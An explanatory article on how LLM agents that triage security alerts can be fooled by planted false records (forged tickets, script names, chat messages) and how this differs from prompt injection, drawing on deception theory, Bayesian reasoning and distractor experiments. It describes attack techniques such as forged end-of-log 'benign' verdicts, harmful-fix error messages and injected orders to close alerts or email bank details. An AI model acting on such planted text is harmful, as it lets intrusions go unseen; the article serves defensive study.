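# How language models handle misleading evidence that contains no instructions

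## What misleading evidence is and how it differs from prompt injection

Detection software scans a company's computer logs for signs of a break-in and raises an alert when it finds one. Analysts at a large organisation may face tens of thousands of alerts a day, and very few are real compromises, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Language models now do part of the sorting. But a model can judge only by the records it reads, and the intruder may have written some of them. The intruder can therefore mislead the model without giving it any instructions, by leaving behind false but plausible material.

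Misleading evidence is material that supports a false conclusion but contains no instructions. In prompt injection, the better-known attack, an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model obeys it as an instruction. The two need different defences, but much published work does not distinguish between them.

### How a model investigates an alert

Alert triage is the decision whether to close a security alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so a wrong dismissal lets an attack continue unseen, while a wrong escalation wastes an analyst's time. Many alerts correctly flag a suspicious pattern, but the activity behind them is legitimate in that company, which only local context can show. Triage therefore consists largely of looking for an innocent explanation, and an intruder would want to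 supply one.

The models that do this work are usually agents, which can call tools such as a log search. An agent starts from the alert, which typically names a rule, a machine, an account and a time. It queries the company's log store, and the matching records go into its context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. It then either queries again or gives a verdict. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that runs searches, looks up file hashes and addresses in a threat database, and reconstructs which program started which. It then labels the alert a true or false positive, with a confidence level and an explanation. The average investigation takes 60 seconds. If an initial check rates the alert low risk, the investigation ends there. Google says the agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC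 agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) presents an experimental system in which the model receives one alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some context about the people and machines involved. It returns a verdict, a confidence score and the identifiers of the events it relied on. In the basic version, a verdict of "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert.

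### Which records an attacker can word

Software fills in most of a log record, such as the time or the number of bytes sent, but other fields copy text that somebody chose. Canale lists the path of the intruder's own program, its command line, the justification a user types when asking for access, and the User-Agent, a string a browser uses to identify itself to a website. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) adds requested web addresses, looked-up domain names and the usernames someone tries at a login page.

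Several of these require no access to the company's internal systems, since anyone who sends a request to a public website adds text to its logs. Errors are especially useful for planting text. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues explain in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a study of agents that repair IT systems, that developers log the input that caused a failure so they can trace the fault. In one of their tests, 120 requests to a demonstration social network left attacker-chosen text in 29 records. They distinguish fields where an outsider can write freely from fields such as the source address, where the options are limited.

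An intruder who has taken over an employee's account can also write tickets, documents and chat messages. A planted artifact is any log entry, file, ticket or message that an attacker creates or words for investigators to read.

### An invented case: the database export

At 02:10 on a weeknight, a service account (an account used by programs, not people) exports a company's customer database to a server that has never received such data before. The export triggers an alert for unusually large reads, and an agent investigates. It finds three records that might explain the export. The first is a change ticket from the previous afternoon for moving the database to a new server that night. The second is the name of the script that ran the export, "migrate_customers". The third is a message in the team's chat, sent from a database administrator's account, telling colleagues to expect heavy load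 after 02:00.

If the migration is real, the agent should close the alert. If an intruder has the administrator's password, one person may have produced all three records in a few minutes, and the customer data is gone. The records contain no instructions to the agent.

Together the three records form a cover story, which is planted text that gives malicious activity a harmless explanation. The intruder can name the script anything, but needs a stolen account to plant the ticket and the message. The hour, the volume and the destination were harder to disguise, but they fit a migration about as well as they fit a theft, so the intruder has no need to deny them.

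*ALIBI* (2026), a study of cover stories inside malicious programs, found that the fit between the story and the evidence matters. Of three stories tried on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most effective presented the program as a security product's self-test, which explained each suspicious function the program used. A story that the file was an academic sample left those functions unexplained. The model still detected the suspicious evidence but treated it as part of the benign account.

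### Altering the evidence or commanding the reader

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the data it works on as a single stream of text. In an example from *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), an agent working through a checklist reads a comment containing an instruction to fetch the vendors' bank account numbers and email them to an outside address. A susceptible agent complies, and the user sees only a finished checklist.

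Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, set this attack beside older ways of tampering with evidence. Their field is digital forensics, where the suspect wrote much of what is on a seized device and the examiner has to read it closely. They follow a piece of evidence through the examination and ask at each step what the suspect could do to it. Does it survive until someone examines it? Does the reader find it? Can the reader process all of it? A "no" at one of these steps gives destruction, hiding or obstruction. Evidence that gets through all of them leaves the suspect two further options, which are to mislead the reader or to command it. Applied to the database export, the five techniques would look like this:

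| Technique | Effect | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The evidence no longer exists | The intruder wipes the export log |
| Hiding | The reader does not find it | The script sits in an encrypted archive |
| Obstruction | The reader cannot process all of it | Thousands of junk records push the export out of the query results |
| Modification | The reader works normally and draws a false conclusion | The ticket, the script name and the chat message |
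| Injection | The reader carries out the attacker's order | A line in the ticket directs AI tools to close related alerts |

Misleading evidence is close to what Breitinger and colleagues call modification, which covers invented evidence and genuine evidence in a false setting, such as a real receipt planted to build an alibi. Their category is slightly broader because it also includes invisible changes to an image's pixels, which make no claim that anyone could believe. Misleading evidence can deceive any reader who takes it at face value, human or machine, whereas a prompt injection works only on the model, because a human examiner recognises an embedded instruction as a strange thing to find on a suspect's disk.

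Whether a text works as misleading evidence or as a prompt injection depends partly on how the reader interprets it. A human examiner would treat a note reading "this file has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check. A language model may treat it as an order to skip the file, and Breitinger and colleagues concede that nobody can fully predict which interpretation a model will adopt. In their demonstration, they prepared a disk with two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note in the style of an automatic picture classifier. The note contained a claim that the animals were triceratopses and an instruction to disregard the earlier label. When they asked a small open model, gemma-4-12b, whether the case held any pictures classified as rhinos, it answered no and cited the note. It is impossible to tell whether the claim or the instruction led to that answer. The model could not view the photographs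 because the connecting software had passed it every file as text. Once the researchers gave it a tool for viewing images, it reported that the note contradicted the photographs. These were single runs on a small model, so they establish that the attack can work but reveal little about how often it does.

### Why instruction detectors miss a false claim

Most defences against prompt injection either separate outside text from the operator's instructions or search it for instructions. Spotlighting takes the first approach, marking outside text so that the model can tell the two apart. DataSentinel takes the second approach by giving a model a known instruction along with the suspect text, then flagging the text if the model doesn't follow the known instruction.

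The migration ticket passes both. Marking it as data changes nothing, because the model already treats it as data and uses it as evidence that somebody planned a migration. The ticket also doesn't divert the model from triage. Canale had told the triage model to treat every field as untrusted, but it still closed attack alerts because of cover stories.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference using 90 cases. In each case, planted text pursues one fixed harmful outcome by up to six routes. In one, a buyer disputes a purchase for which the order record authorises a refund of $899.99. In the planted text, the buyer can either demand $1,074.99 outright or falsely state that this is the authorised total. The paper also tests a defence that detects and strips suspicious content. With two models behind it, the defence fully removed 78–85% of the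 texts that pushed a goal, but only 26–34% of those that misstated the current facts or the meaning of a displayed value. Across five models, 2.4% of the goal-pushing attacks still succeeded under this defence, compared with 12.1% of the false statements of fact.

So the detector caught some false claims, but it was much worse at catching them. Even with no defence, false statements of fact succeeded in only 18.6% of runs. The low success rates need careful reading, though, because in every one of these cases the user's request settled the disputed point or named a record or procedure that did. An agent looking at the migration ticket may have no such record, or the ticket may be the record.

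Zhang and colleagues also draw the boundary differently, defining prompt injection by authority. They count planted content as an injection whenever it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to settle, whether or not it contains a command. A false claim on a matter the source does have authority over is misinformation. By that rule, the script name in the database case is an injection, because a file name has no authority to approve an export. The ticket might be misinformation if the company treats its ticket system as the register of approved work. This rule is useful for designing defences, because software can check where a value came from more easily than whether it is true. It is less suited to comparing models with human analysts, because a false ticket may persuade both in the same way, and a definition based on content treats both cases alike.

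### Three borderline items

A workable test for misleading evidence, which the ticket easily passes, is to remove every instruction from the text and ask whether the rest would still support the false conclusion for a reader who knows the text is part of the evidence.

A forged end-of-log marker is a form of prompt injection, though it resembles misleading evidence because it contains no instruction. Pandey and Bhujang placed such markers inside fields like the requested web address and followed them with a final classification of "benign". The added text offers no innocent explanation of the attack in the same record. It works if the model mistakes where the log ends and takes the verdict for the system's own. A reader who can see that the words are inside a web address learns nothing from them. With no defence in place, GPT-4o-mini, an older and small OpenAI model, left out the attack,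 played it down or judged it harmless in 96% of its summaries of such records.

Error messages that recommend a repair can combine misleading evidence with advice. Pasquini and colleagues planted texts that give a false cause for a fault and then a harmful fix for it. The false diagnosis alone would be misleading evidence, while the fix reads as advice of the sort that real incident notes contain. The researchers distinguish their method from classical injection because the agent keeps its task and picks the harmful repair as the best solution. The injection detectors they tried missed most or all of these texts. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) classifies very similar log entries as prompt injection. It also reports that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials on harmless logs with no attacker involved, so a model that runs the commands it finds in logs may not have been persuaded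 of anything.

Misleading evidence can also be a note claiming that someone has "already reviewed" the material. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) added comments to vulnerable code claiming that a security team had audited it. One example cites an invented ticket number and ends with an order not to flag the flaw. Without the order, the comment would still be a false assurance (a false claim that something is safe), so it is misleading evidence with an injection attached. These comments had no significant effect on any of the eight models tested.

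### Related terms and open questions

Researchers have studied some related problems for longer than misleading evidence. A distractor is material in the input that is irrelevant to the right answer, such as a page of routine logins around the database export. It doesn't support any conclusion, but it can still do harm by taking up room. A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between a model's input and what it learned in training, or between two parts of the input. For example, the migration ticket might name a server that the company's inventory does not list.

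Anchoring happens when an earlier number or suggestion pulls a later judgment toward it, as when an alert arrives already marked "low severity". Premature closure means committing to a conclusion before there is enough evidence. Tsegai and colleagues saw something like this in four of the five agent designs they compared. Those agents retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It might use that reasoning to check the ticket against the inventory, or to work out why a migration would naturally run at 02:10.

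A defender first needs to know how often a plausible false record changes a verdict that the model would otherwise have got right. A high rate would not by itself show a weakness peculiar to machines, because tickets and chat messages persuade people too. The second question is therefore whether models settle on the harmless explanation sooner than human analysts who see the same records. The third is what reduces the effect, and in particular whether reasoning models or prompts that ask for alternative hypotheses help. Few experiments have planted false records in a security investigation. Many more concern question answering, medicine or code audit, so applying their results to the database export requires inference.

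## What theory predicts about forged evidence

The theory of planted evidence comes mostly from the study of war. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, sort deceptions by their effect on the target. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure which of several explanations is true, while misleading deception makes the target confident in one false explanation. The intruder who exported the customer database could try either. Scattered hints of a migration, an audit and a faulty backup job might stall the investigation. The ticket, the script name and the chat message would end the investigation because they all support the migration explanation.

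On this account, a deception succeeds only if it changes what the target believes, then changes what the target does, and the target's action benefits the deceiver. Many deceptions are counted as successful when they have changed only the target's beliefs. If an agent believes the migration ticket but escalates the alert anyway, the intruder does not benefit.

Plan Bodyguard, the Allied deception around the 1944 Normandy landings, relied largely on ambiguity. The Allies staged threats against Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them in France. Each threat had to be plausible and too serious for the Germans to ignore. Distractors such as junk log entries don't meet that requirement, because they offer no rival explanation.

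The German attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 is an example of misleading deception. Germany could not hide the troops massing on the border, so it presented them as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected an ultimatum before any attack, and Hitler encouraged that rumour. Daniel and Herbig quote the deception scholar Barton Whaley, who described Stalin as "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". The database intruder has much the same problem as Germany, because the export is too large to hide and the intruder needs a cover story that explains it.

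In practice the two types overlap, because a misleading deception that fails to convince may still leave the target confused. Daniel and colleagues expect purely misleading deception to be rare, because prudent commanders keep some forces back in case they are wrong. Even the German generals who expected the main landing at Calais spread troops from Belgium to Cherbourg. An agent triaging alerts has no such reserve, because closing an alert commits it entirely to one explanation.

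### Certainty and error

Suppose an agent has seen the export but none of the three notes. It gives theft a probability of 0.6, a planned migration 0.3 and a faulty backup job 0.1. Entropy measures its uncertainty in bits, as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each explanation. Entropy is zero when one explanation has all the probability. With three explanations it peaks at 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely. The intruder did steal the data, and the figures are invented:

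| Planted evidence | Theft (true) | Migration | Faulty job | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 bits |
| Ambiguity-increasing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 bits |
| Misleading | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 bits |

Misleading evidence leaves the agent wrong and more certain than it was at the start. Honest evidence also lowers uncertainty on average, so from outside this looks like a successful investigation. The two cases differ in the probability p that the agent assigns to the true explanation. The surprise of learning the truth, −log₂ p, is 0.74 bits at the start, 1.58 after the ambiguous evidence and 4.32 after the misleading evidence, but calculating it requires knowing the true explanation. A safeguard that refers uncertain cases to a person would therefore catch the ambiguous case in the middle row of the table but miss the misleading case in the last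 row.

### Why deceivers build on expectations

Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) applied findings from experiments on human judgment to military intelligence. Its main conclusion is that reinforcing a target's existing belief is far easier than changing it. Analysts receive information in small pieces and fit each one into their existing view, because no single piece is enough to overturn it. A deception that supports what the target already believes can even survive leaks, because the target explains them away.

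As support, Heuer cites Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and 79% of the cases exploited what the victim already believed. The success rate may be too high as a general estimate, since historians are more likely to study deceptions that worked. Daniel and Herbig object that a target who already held the false belief might have kept it without being deceived.

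Most alerts are harmless, so whoever triages an alert expects it to be harmless too. A forged migration ticket fits that expectation, but an intruder who wanted to frame an innocent administrator for theft would have to overcome it.

### The database export by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a ticket should count as evidence. The odds of an attack after seeing the ticket equal the odds before, multiplied by the ticket's likelihood ratio, which is its probability under an attack divided by its probability under a harmless explanation. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of an attack, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

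If the prior probability of an attack is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. That is a generous estimate, since few real alerts are attacks. If an export this unusual is eight times as likely in an attack as without one, the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

Now the agent finds the ticket. Suppose a matching ticket exists in 50% of harmless cases and, by coincidence, in 2% of attacks. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04, so the odds of attack fall to 0.08 to 1, a probability of about 7%. But the 2% figure assumes that attackers don't write tickets. If they forge one 40% of the time, a ticket with exactly the same wording has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, so the odds are 1.6 to 1 and the probability of attack is still about 62%.

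The result is sensitive to that assumption even at rates well below 40%. Canale's basic system closes an alert at 0.7 confidence. If that confidence were an accurate probability, the ticket would justify closing this alert only if it appeared in fewer than about 11% of attacks. At 50% the ticket would carry no information, and above 50% it would be evidence of attack.

Defenders have little hope of measuring the real rate of forgery, because a successful forgery gets the alert closed and leaves no case to count. The rate would also rise if agents closed alerts more readily based on a ticket, because forging one would become more worthwhile.

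The prior matters too. An agent that started at even odds would need a cover story four times as strong to reach the same verdict. This effect is milder than the one Heuer describes. Under Bayes' rule, an expectation changes the final odds but not the weight of each new record, whereas Heuer's analysts also give less weight to records that don't fit what they expect.

Heuer also reports that once people judge a source reliable enough, they reason as though it were certain. In the database case, an analyst who decides that the ticket system is generally sound and stops considering forgery ends up at 7%, when the right answer may be 62%.

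Distrusting all evidence is a poor defense against forgery. An agent that ignores only the ticket stays at 67%, but one that distrusts every record, including the export log that software wrote, returns to the prior of 20% and has a stronger case for closing the alert than before. Heuer makes the same argument about people. When analysts doubt all the evidence, they fall back on their preconceptions and tend to dismiss as deceptive whatever contradicts them. Whaley found ten cases in which an enemy obtained detailed military plans before an attack. The recipients believed all five sets that were fabricated and rejected four of the five that were genuine.

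### Three notes from one author

The ticket is one of three notes. An agent might give each note a likelihood ratio of 0.04 and multiply the three ratios. The combined ratio would be 0.000064, and the probability of attack would drop to about 1 in 7,800.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the notes are independent, meaning that under either hypothesis, the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the others. These notes are far from independent, because one intruder with the administrator's password could have produced all three. Suppose the three notes always appear together, in 50% of harmless cases and 2% of attacks. Their joint ratio is then 0.04, the same as for the ticket alone, and the probability of attack is still 7%. Treating the notes as independent would make that probability almost 600 times too small.

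An error of that size can change the decision. If missing an attack is 100 times as bad as a needless escalation, the agent should escalate anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. It should therefore escalate a case when that chance is 7% and close it when the chance is 1 in 7,800.

Even an agent that allows for forgery can make this mistake. If it assumes the 40% rate and gives each note a ratio of only 0.8, but still multiplies the ratios, then seven notes, which an intruder could write in a few minutes, raise the probability of the harmless explanation above 70%.

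Agreement between sources is good evidence when the sources could not have coordinated. People who made up falsehoods independently would probably contradict one another, so their agreement is hard to explain unless the story is true. But one author can make any number of records agree whether or not the story is true, so agreement among those records is almost no evidence for it. Military deceivers exploited this. A planner at the Allied headquarters wrote in 1944 that an enemy reacts only to information from one source "confirmed by at least one other". The British could supply that confirmation because they controlled the whole German spy network in Britain, so the reports that Berlin thought came from many informants in effect had one author.

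Heuer adds that people are more confident in a small body of consistent evidence than in a larger body with some contradictions. A forger can easily produce a small, consistent set, while real work tends to leave a larger one with some contradictions. Suppose a real migration with a ticket also has a chat message 70% of the time and a clearly named script 70% of the time, while a forger always supplies both. All three notes then appear in about 25% of harmless cases and 40% of attacks. Seeing all three raises the probability of attack from 67% to 77%, so the more consistent story should arouse more suspicion. This result depends on the invented 70% figure and would reverse if forgers were careless.

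Theodore Sarbin, one of Daniel's co-authors, took a more favourable view of coherence. He proposed that people with a talent for empathy should examine whether suspect information forms a logical, credible plot, and expected this to detect deception better than statistical methods. This approach might well catch a careless forger, such as one whose ticket names a server that does not exist, but it is much weaker against a careful one. Daniel and colleagues cite one expert's estimate that a deception should be 80 to 90 percent true, so most of the details an investigator checks will be correct.

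A record the intruder cannot alter is more useful than further notes of the same kind. Suppose the stolen account cannot edit the company's server inventory, which lists the destination in 90% of real migrations and 5% of thefts with a forged ticket. Finding the server there would lower the probability of attack from 62% to about 8%, and not finding it would raise it to 94%. Heuer likewise advises analysts to ask what else they would expect to observe if a hypothesis were true, and to take its absence seriously. People seldom do this unprompted, which is why deceivers can leave things out without being caught. Heuer also recommends judging each piece of evidence by how well it distinguishes among all the hypotheses, an idea that underlies analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

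### What each type should do to an automated investigator

An agent facing three equally likely explanations has good reason to run another query, but every query takes time and money. If the queries don't settle the matter, the agent has to pass the alert to a person. With a single alert, this is a poor outcome for the intruder, because somebody is now looking at the theft. Ambiguity helps if the intruder needs only a delay, perhaps an hour to finish copying the data, or can make many alerts ambiguous. Making 100 harmless alerts a day look doubtful would use up 50 hours of analysts' time, at half an hour per alert. US Army doctrine, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists delayed decisions and operational paralysis among the expected effects of deception that increases ambiguity.

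Misleading evidence should have the opposite effect on almost everything a manager can observe. The agent should find an explanation early, run fewer queries and close the alert with high confidence, so each alert takes less time and costs less. Tsegai and colleagues saw shorter searches before dismissals, which is consistent with this prediction but doesn't show that a forged record would have this effect.

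Daniel and Herbig argue that a deceiver whose signals go unnoticed is probably no worse off. The calculation is consistent with this, since the agent's estimate stays at 67% if it ignores the ticket. In alert triage, however, an attacker is worse off if the agent recognises the forgery. People doing legitimate work rarely forge tickets, so a forged one is close to proof of an attack.

### Work on automated observers

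Researchers in automated planning have turned both types of deception into mathematical objectives. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) considers an agent that travels to a goal while an observer, itself a mathematical model, infers the goal from the path so far. In "exaggeration" the agent heads towards a decoy. It tries to minimise 1 plus the probability the observer gives to the true goal, minus the probability of the most likely decoy. For the three rows of the table above, the result would be 1.3, 1.0 and 0.15, so misleading the observer scores much better than confusing it. In "ambiguity" the agent avoids favouring any goal for as long as it can. The parallel with Daniel and Herbig is close, but this observer watches movements and never has to decide whether to believe a document.

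The closest application to security investigation is *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026), which proposes a framework in which a language model suggests explanations for an intruder's behaviour. The system accepts an explanation only if its score passes a threshold and beats every incompatible explanation's score by a set margin. Otherwise it reports the competing explanations and the evidence that would decide between them. Pareschi describes ambiguity-increasing deception, in which an intruder arranges the evidence so that no explanation scores well enough, and misleading deception, in which an intruder strengthens a false explanation that the defender was already likely to accept. A third pattern, imitating a different attacker, appeared in the Olympic Destroyer malware.

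Withholding judgment protects the system against engineered ambiguity but not against a well-built false explanation, which clears both the threshold and the margin. Pareschi acknowledges this weakness, calls it the most consequential of the patterns, and accepts that no framework can fully neutralise an adversary who models it. The framework can still suspend judgment when familiar techniques fit together in an unfamiliar way. Pareschi works through examples by calculation and does not test whether a language model resists forged evidence.

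No published experiment appears to compare ambiguity-increasing with misleading deception on a model-driven investigator. Related security research mostly addresses other questions. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) surveys formal models in which defenders deceive attackers. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the hacker conference DEF CON, Seymour lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations and "denial of analysis" as effects an attacker can have on security agents through their logs. These resemble the effects of the two types of deception, but Seymour's method is prompt injection.

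### How real models weigh a ticket

These calculations don't predict what a language model will do when it reads the ticket, because a model can reach a verdict without computing a likelihood ratio. It may ignore who could have written a record, count three notes as three independent sources, or overestimate the chance of forgery. Heuer's findings come from people, so experiments are needed to find out whether models share these habits.

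Such experiments could use this calculation to measure how much weight a model gives the ticket, by asking it for the probability of attack before and after it sees the ticket. If the answer falls from 67% to 20%, the model has given the ticket a likelihood ratio of 0.125. If half of harmless cases have tickets, that ratio is right only if about 6% of attacks have one too. A defender could then judge whether 6% is reasonable for a ticket system that an attacker can write to from any stolen account. The method works only if the model's stated probabilities match the verdicts it gives.

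## Experiments that add irrelevant material

The simplest way to test how a model weighs evidence is to add irrelevant material, called a distractor, to questions the model can already answer. A distractor is equally likely to be present whatever the right answer is, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should leave the model's answer unchanged. Researchers therefore count any loss of accuracy as error. A forged ticket has no fixed correct weight, because the weight it should get depends on how often attackers forge tickets.

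In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this design to school arithmetic. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model must give Jessica's age. Adding a sentence about the age of Claire's father does not change the answer, 24. With one such sentence per problem, the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex fell from 95.0% to 72.4%. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it was off-topic (80.7%). Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy only to 77.8%. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) reported accuracy drops of up to 65% after adding a single clause that seemed relevant but was not.

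### Eleven tasks and three kinds of distractor

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader version on seven reasoning models, using 2,766 questions from eleven existing test sets. Three sets require answers from supplied documents, and three test hard reasoning in logic, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Three more are multiple-choice tests of alignment, one for social bias and two for signs of self-awareness and a survival instinct. In the last two, an agent uses tools to serve retail or airline customers.

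Each model saw every question alone, then with random documents, then with unrelated chat histories, and finally with what the researchers call hard negatives. These are passages that closely resemble the question but are no help in answering it. The document tasks already came with such passages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. It also checked that each new passage left the right answer unchanged and did not give it away. The table shows plain averages of the eleven scores, in per cent:

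| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Closely related passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

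Every model lost accuracy with every kind of distractor, and closely related passages caused the largest losses in all seven. The paper's headline drop of up to 80% is larger than any in the table because it uses the harmonic mean, which a single very low score, such as the Llama-based model's 0.8 on the retail task, can pull down. On a plain average, that model lost 45% of its score and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 29%. However, many of the tests counted a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so the results may understate the loss of accuracy on a single attempt.

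The drop also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With closely related passages added, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 in competition mathematics, where the problem contains everything needed to solve it. On two of the three document tasks, it fell from 84.0 to 33.0 and from 87.3 to 37.4. Alert triage is more like the document tasks, because the agent has to pick the few records that matter out of many that don't. Large losses aren't inevitable, even on document tasks. On one of those two, five of the seven models lost more than half their score, but DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost less than a tenth.

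The test of social bias shows a similar contrast. DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.0 without distractors, 87.0 with random documents and 33.7 with closely related passages. The paper's text attributes the large fall to random documents, but its results show that the related passages caused it.

Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a document search and a calculator. These agents scored higher than the plain models on questions without distractors, but lower under all three kinds of distractor. The researchers suggest that agents accept whatever their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps. This is plausible, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two causes.

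### Why closely related passages do more damage

A distractor, or irrelevant passage, is harder for a model to rule out when it shares the question's subject. Lee and colleagues sorted distractors by their similarity to the question and found that accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as similarity rose. Longer distractors did not produce longer output, so similarity seems to matter more than length. In a separate test on arithmetic, Qwen3-4B gave far more attention to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input.) This correlation does not establish that attention to the distractor caused the errors, because a model may also attend to a passage in order to dismiss it.

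*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines the components of five small open models that normally extract the answer from a helpful passage. These components attended strongly to any word of the right type, so a question about a capital made them attend to "Madrid" even where the surrounding words had nothing to do with capitals. They attended little to unrelated filler. A closely related passage is likely to contain many words of the right type. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) also reports larger losses from distractors on the same topic than from random ones, in multilingual questions that need facts from two documents.

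Another possible explanation, which matters more for planted evidence, is that some of the damage comes from misleading evidence rather than distraction. Lee and colleagues checked that their written passages did not change or reveal the right answer, but they don't describe checking whether the passages supported a wrong one. They also call the passages for the science questions "conflicting".

In the database case, a page of routine logins would be a random distractor. A genuine ticket for last week's migration of a different database would be a closely related one. An agent that overlooked the ticket's date and database name could conclude that it explained the export, without the intruder having to forge anything.

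### Longer reasoning and shorter checks

Lee and colleagues found that when distractors were present, accuracy fell as models used more reasoning, a pattern that *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) had already reported. This could be only because hard questions take longer. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) accounted for that by sampling five answers to each question and comparing the short ones with the long ones. Irrelevant sentences in the question made the reasoning longer and lowered accuracy, while irrelevant objects in the picture lowered accuracy without adding length. Comparing answers to the same question still doesn't prove that length causes the error, since a model that has gone wrong may write more.

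Reasoning can also lead a model to use irrelevant material in its argument. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that reasoning-tuned vision models mention irrelevant objects more often than the models they derive from, particularly in wrong answers.

Wholly unrelated text has a different effect, which is to shorten models' reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models difficult problems both alone and after either passages of Shakespeare or an unrelated problem. The added text shortened reasoning by up to 74%. With the Shakespeare passages, five models' accuracy on olympiad mathematics fell by between 2.5 and 9.8 percentage points. The models were not confused about the task, since they briefly remarked that the text was irrelevant and moved on.

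Most of the lost reasoning was the model checking its work. The researchers took nearly complete reasoning from Qwen3-32B, cut off the end, and let the model continue with and without 16,000 tokens of padding (a token is a word or part of one). It stopped within 64 tokens in 46% of cases with the padding and 21% without. When shown the same reasoning from the unpadded problems, it also gave the highest confidence score more often with padding (90% of the time) than without (62%). A prompt asking for maximum effort lengthened the reasoning slightly, but padding still shortened it by about as much.

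This resembles premature closure, although nobody had offered the model a false answer to settle on. It also suggests that junk records, even without overflowing an agent's context, might make the agent less likely to check a harmless explanation it already has. None of these studies tested that on an investigation.

### What prompting and training recovered

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three of the smaller models. A prompt designed for finding facts in large collections of documents barely helped the two Qwen models against closely related passages. Three methods that refine the prompt or reorganise the context beforehand gave limited gains, partly because they also rely on language models that distractors can mislead. Fine-tuning on worked examples with distractors made both Qwen models worse.

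Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, did better. The researchers rewarded right answers and added a second reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful passage into a marked part of the reasoning. A judge model compared that extract with a known correct source. With closely related passages as distractors, the combined reward raised the plain average score from 34.4 to 42.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 26.8 to 42.4 for the Llama-based model. Qwen3-30B rose only from 50.3 to 52.7, a gain that means little because its starting score was almost ten points higher than in the main comparison, which used the same model name and the same kind of distractor.

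### Where the effect has shrunk

All seven models in *Lost in the Noise* date from 2025, and some newer models lose very little accuracy on average when the added text is unrelated to the question. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four test sets. With reasoning switched off, average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. In the Shakespeare test, Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy on graduate-level science. Open models can also stay accurate when the padding is clearly separate. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, mixed irrelevant rules into a four-step deduction. Most of their 16 models stayed accurate with 32 or more irrelevant rules, but contradictory premises caused far more errors.

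A model's average score can stay steady while its answers to individual questions change. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that scores on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26 points for GPT-5.4 and 10 points for GPT-5.5, after a correction for chance. Gains on other questions offset these losses in the average. A low level of reasoning sharply reduced the instability for GPT-5.4, but some questions were still badly affected even at high levels. The affected questions differed from model to model, and a model was somewhat more likely to change its answer when it had initially been unsure.

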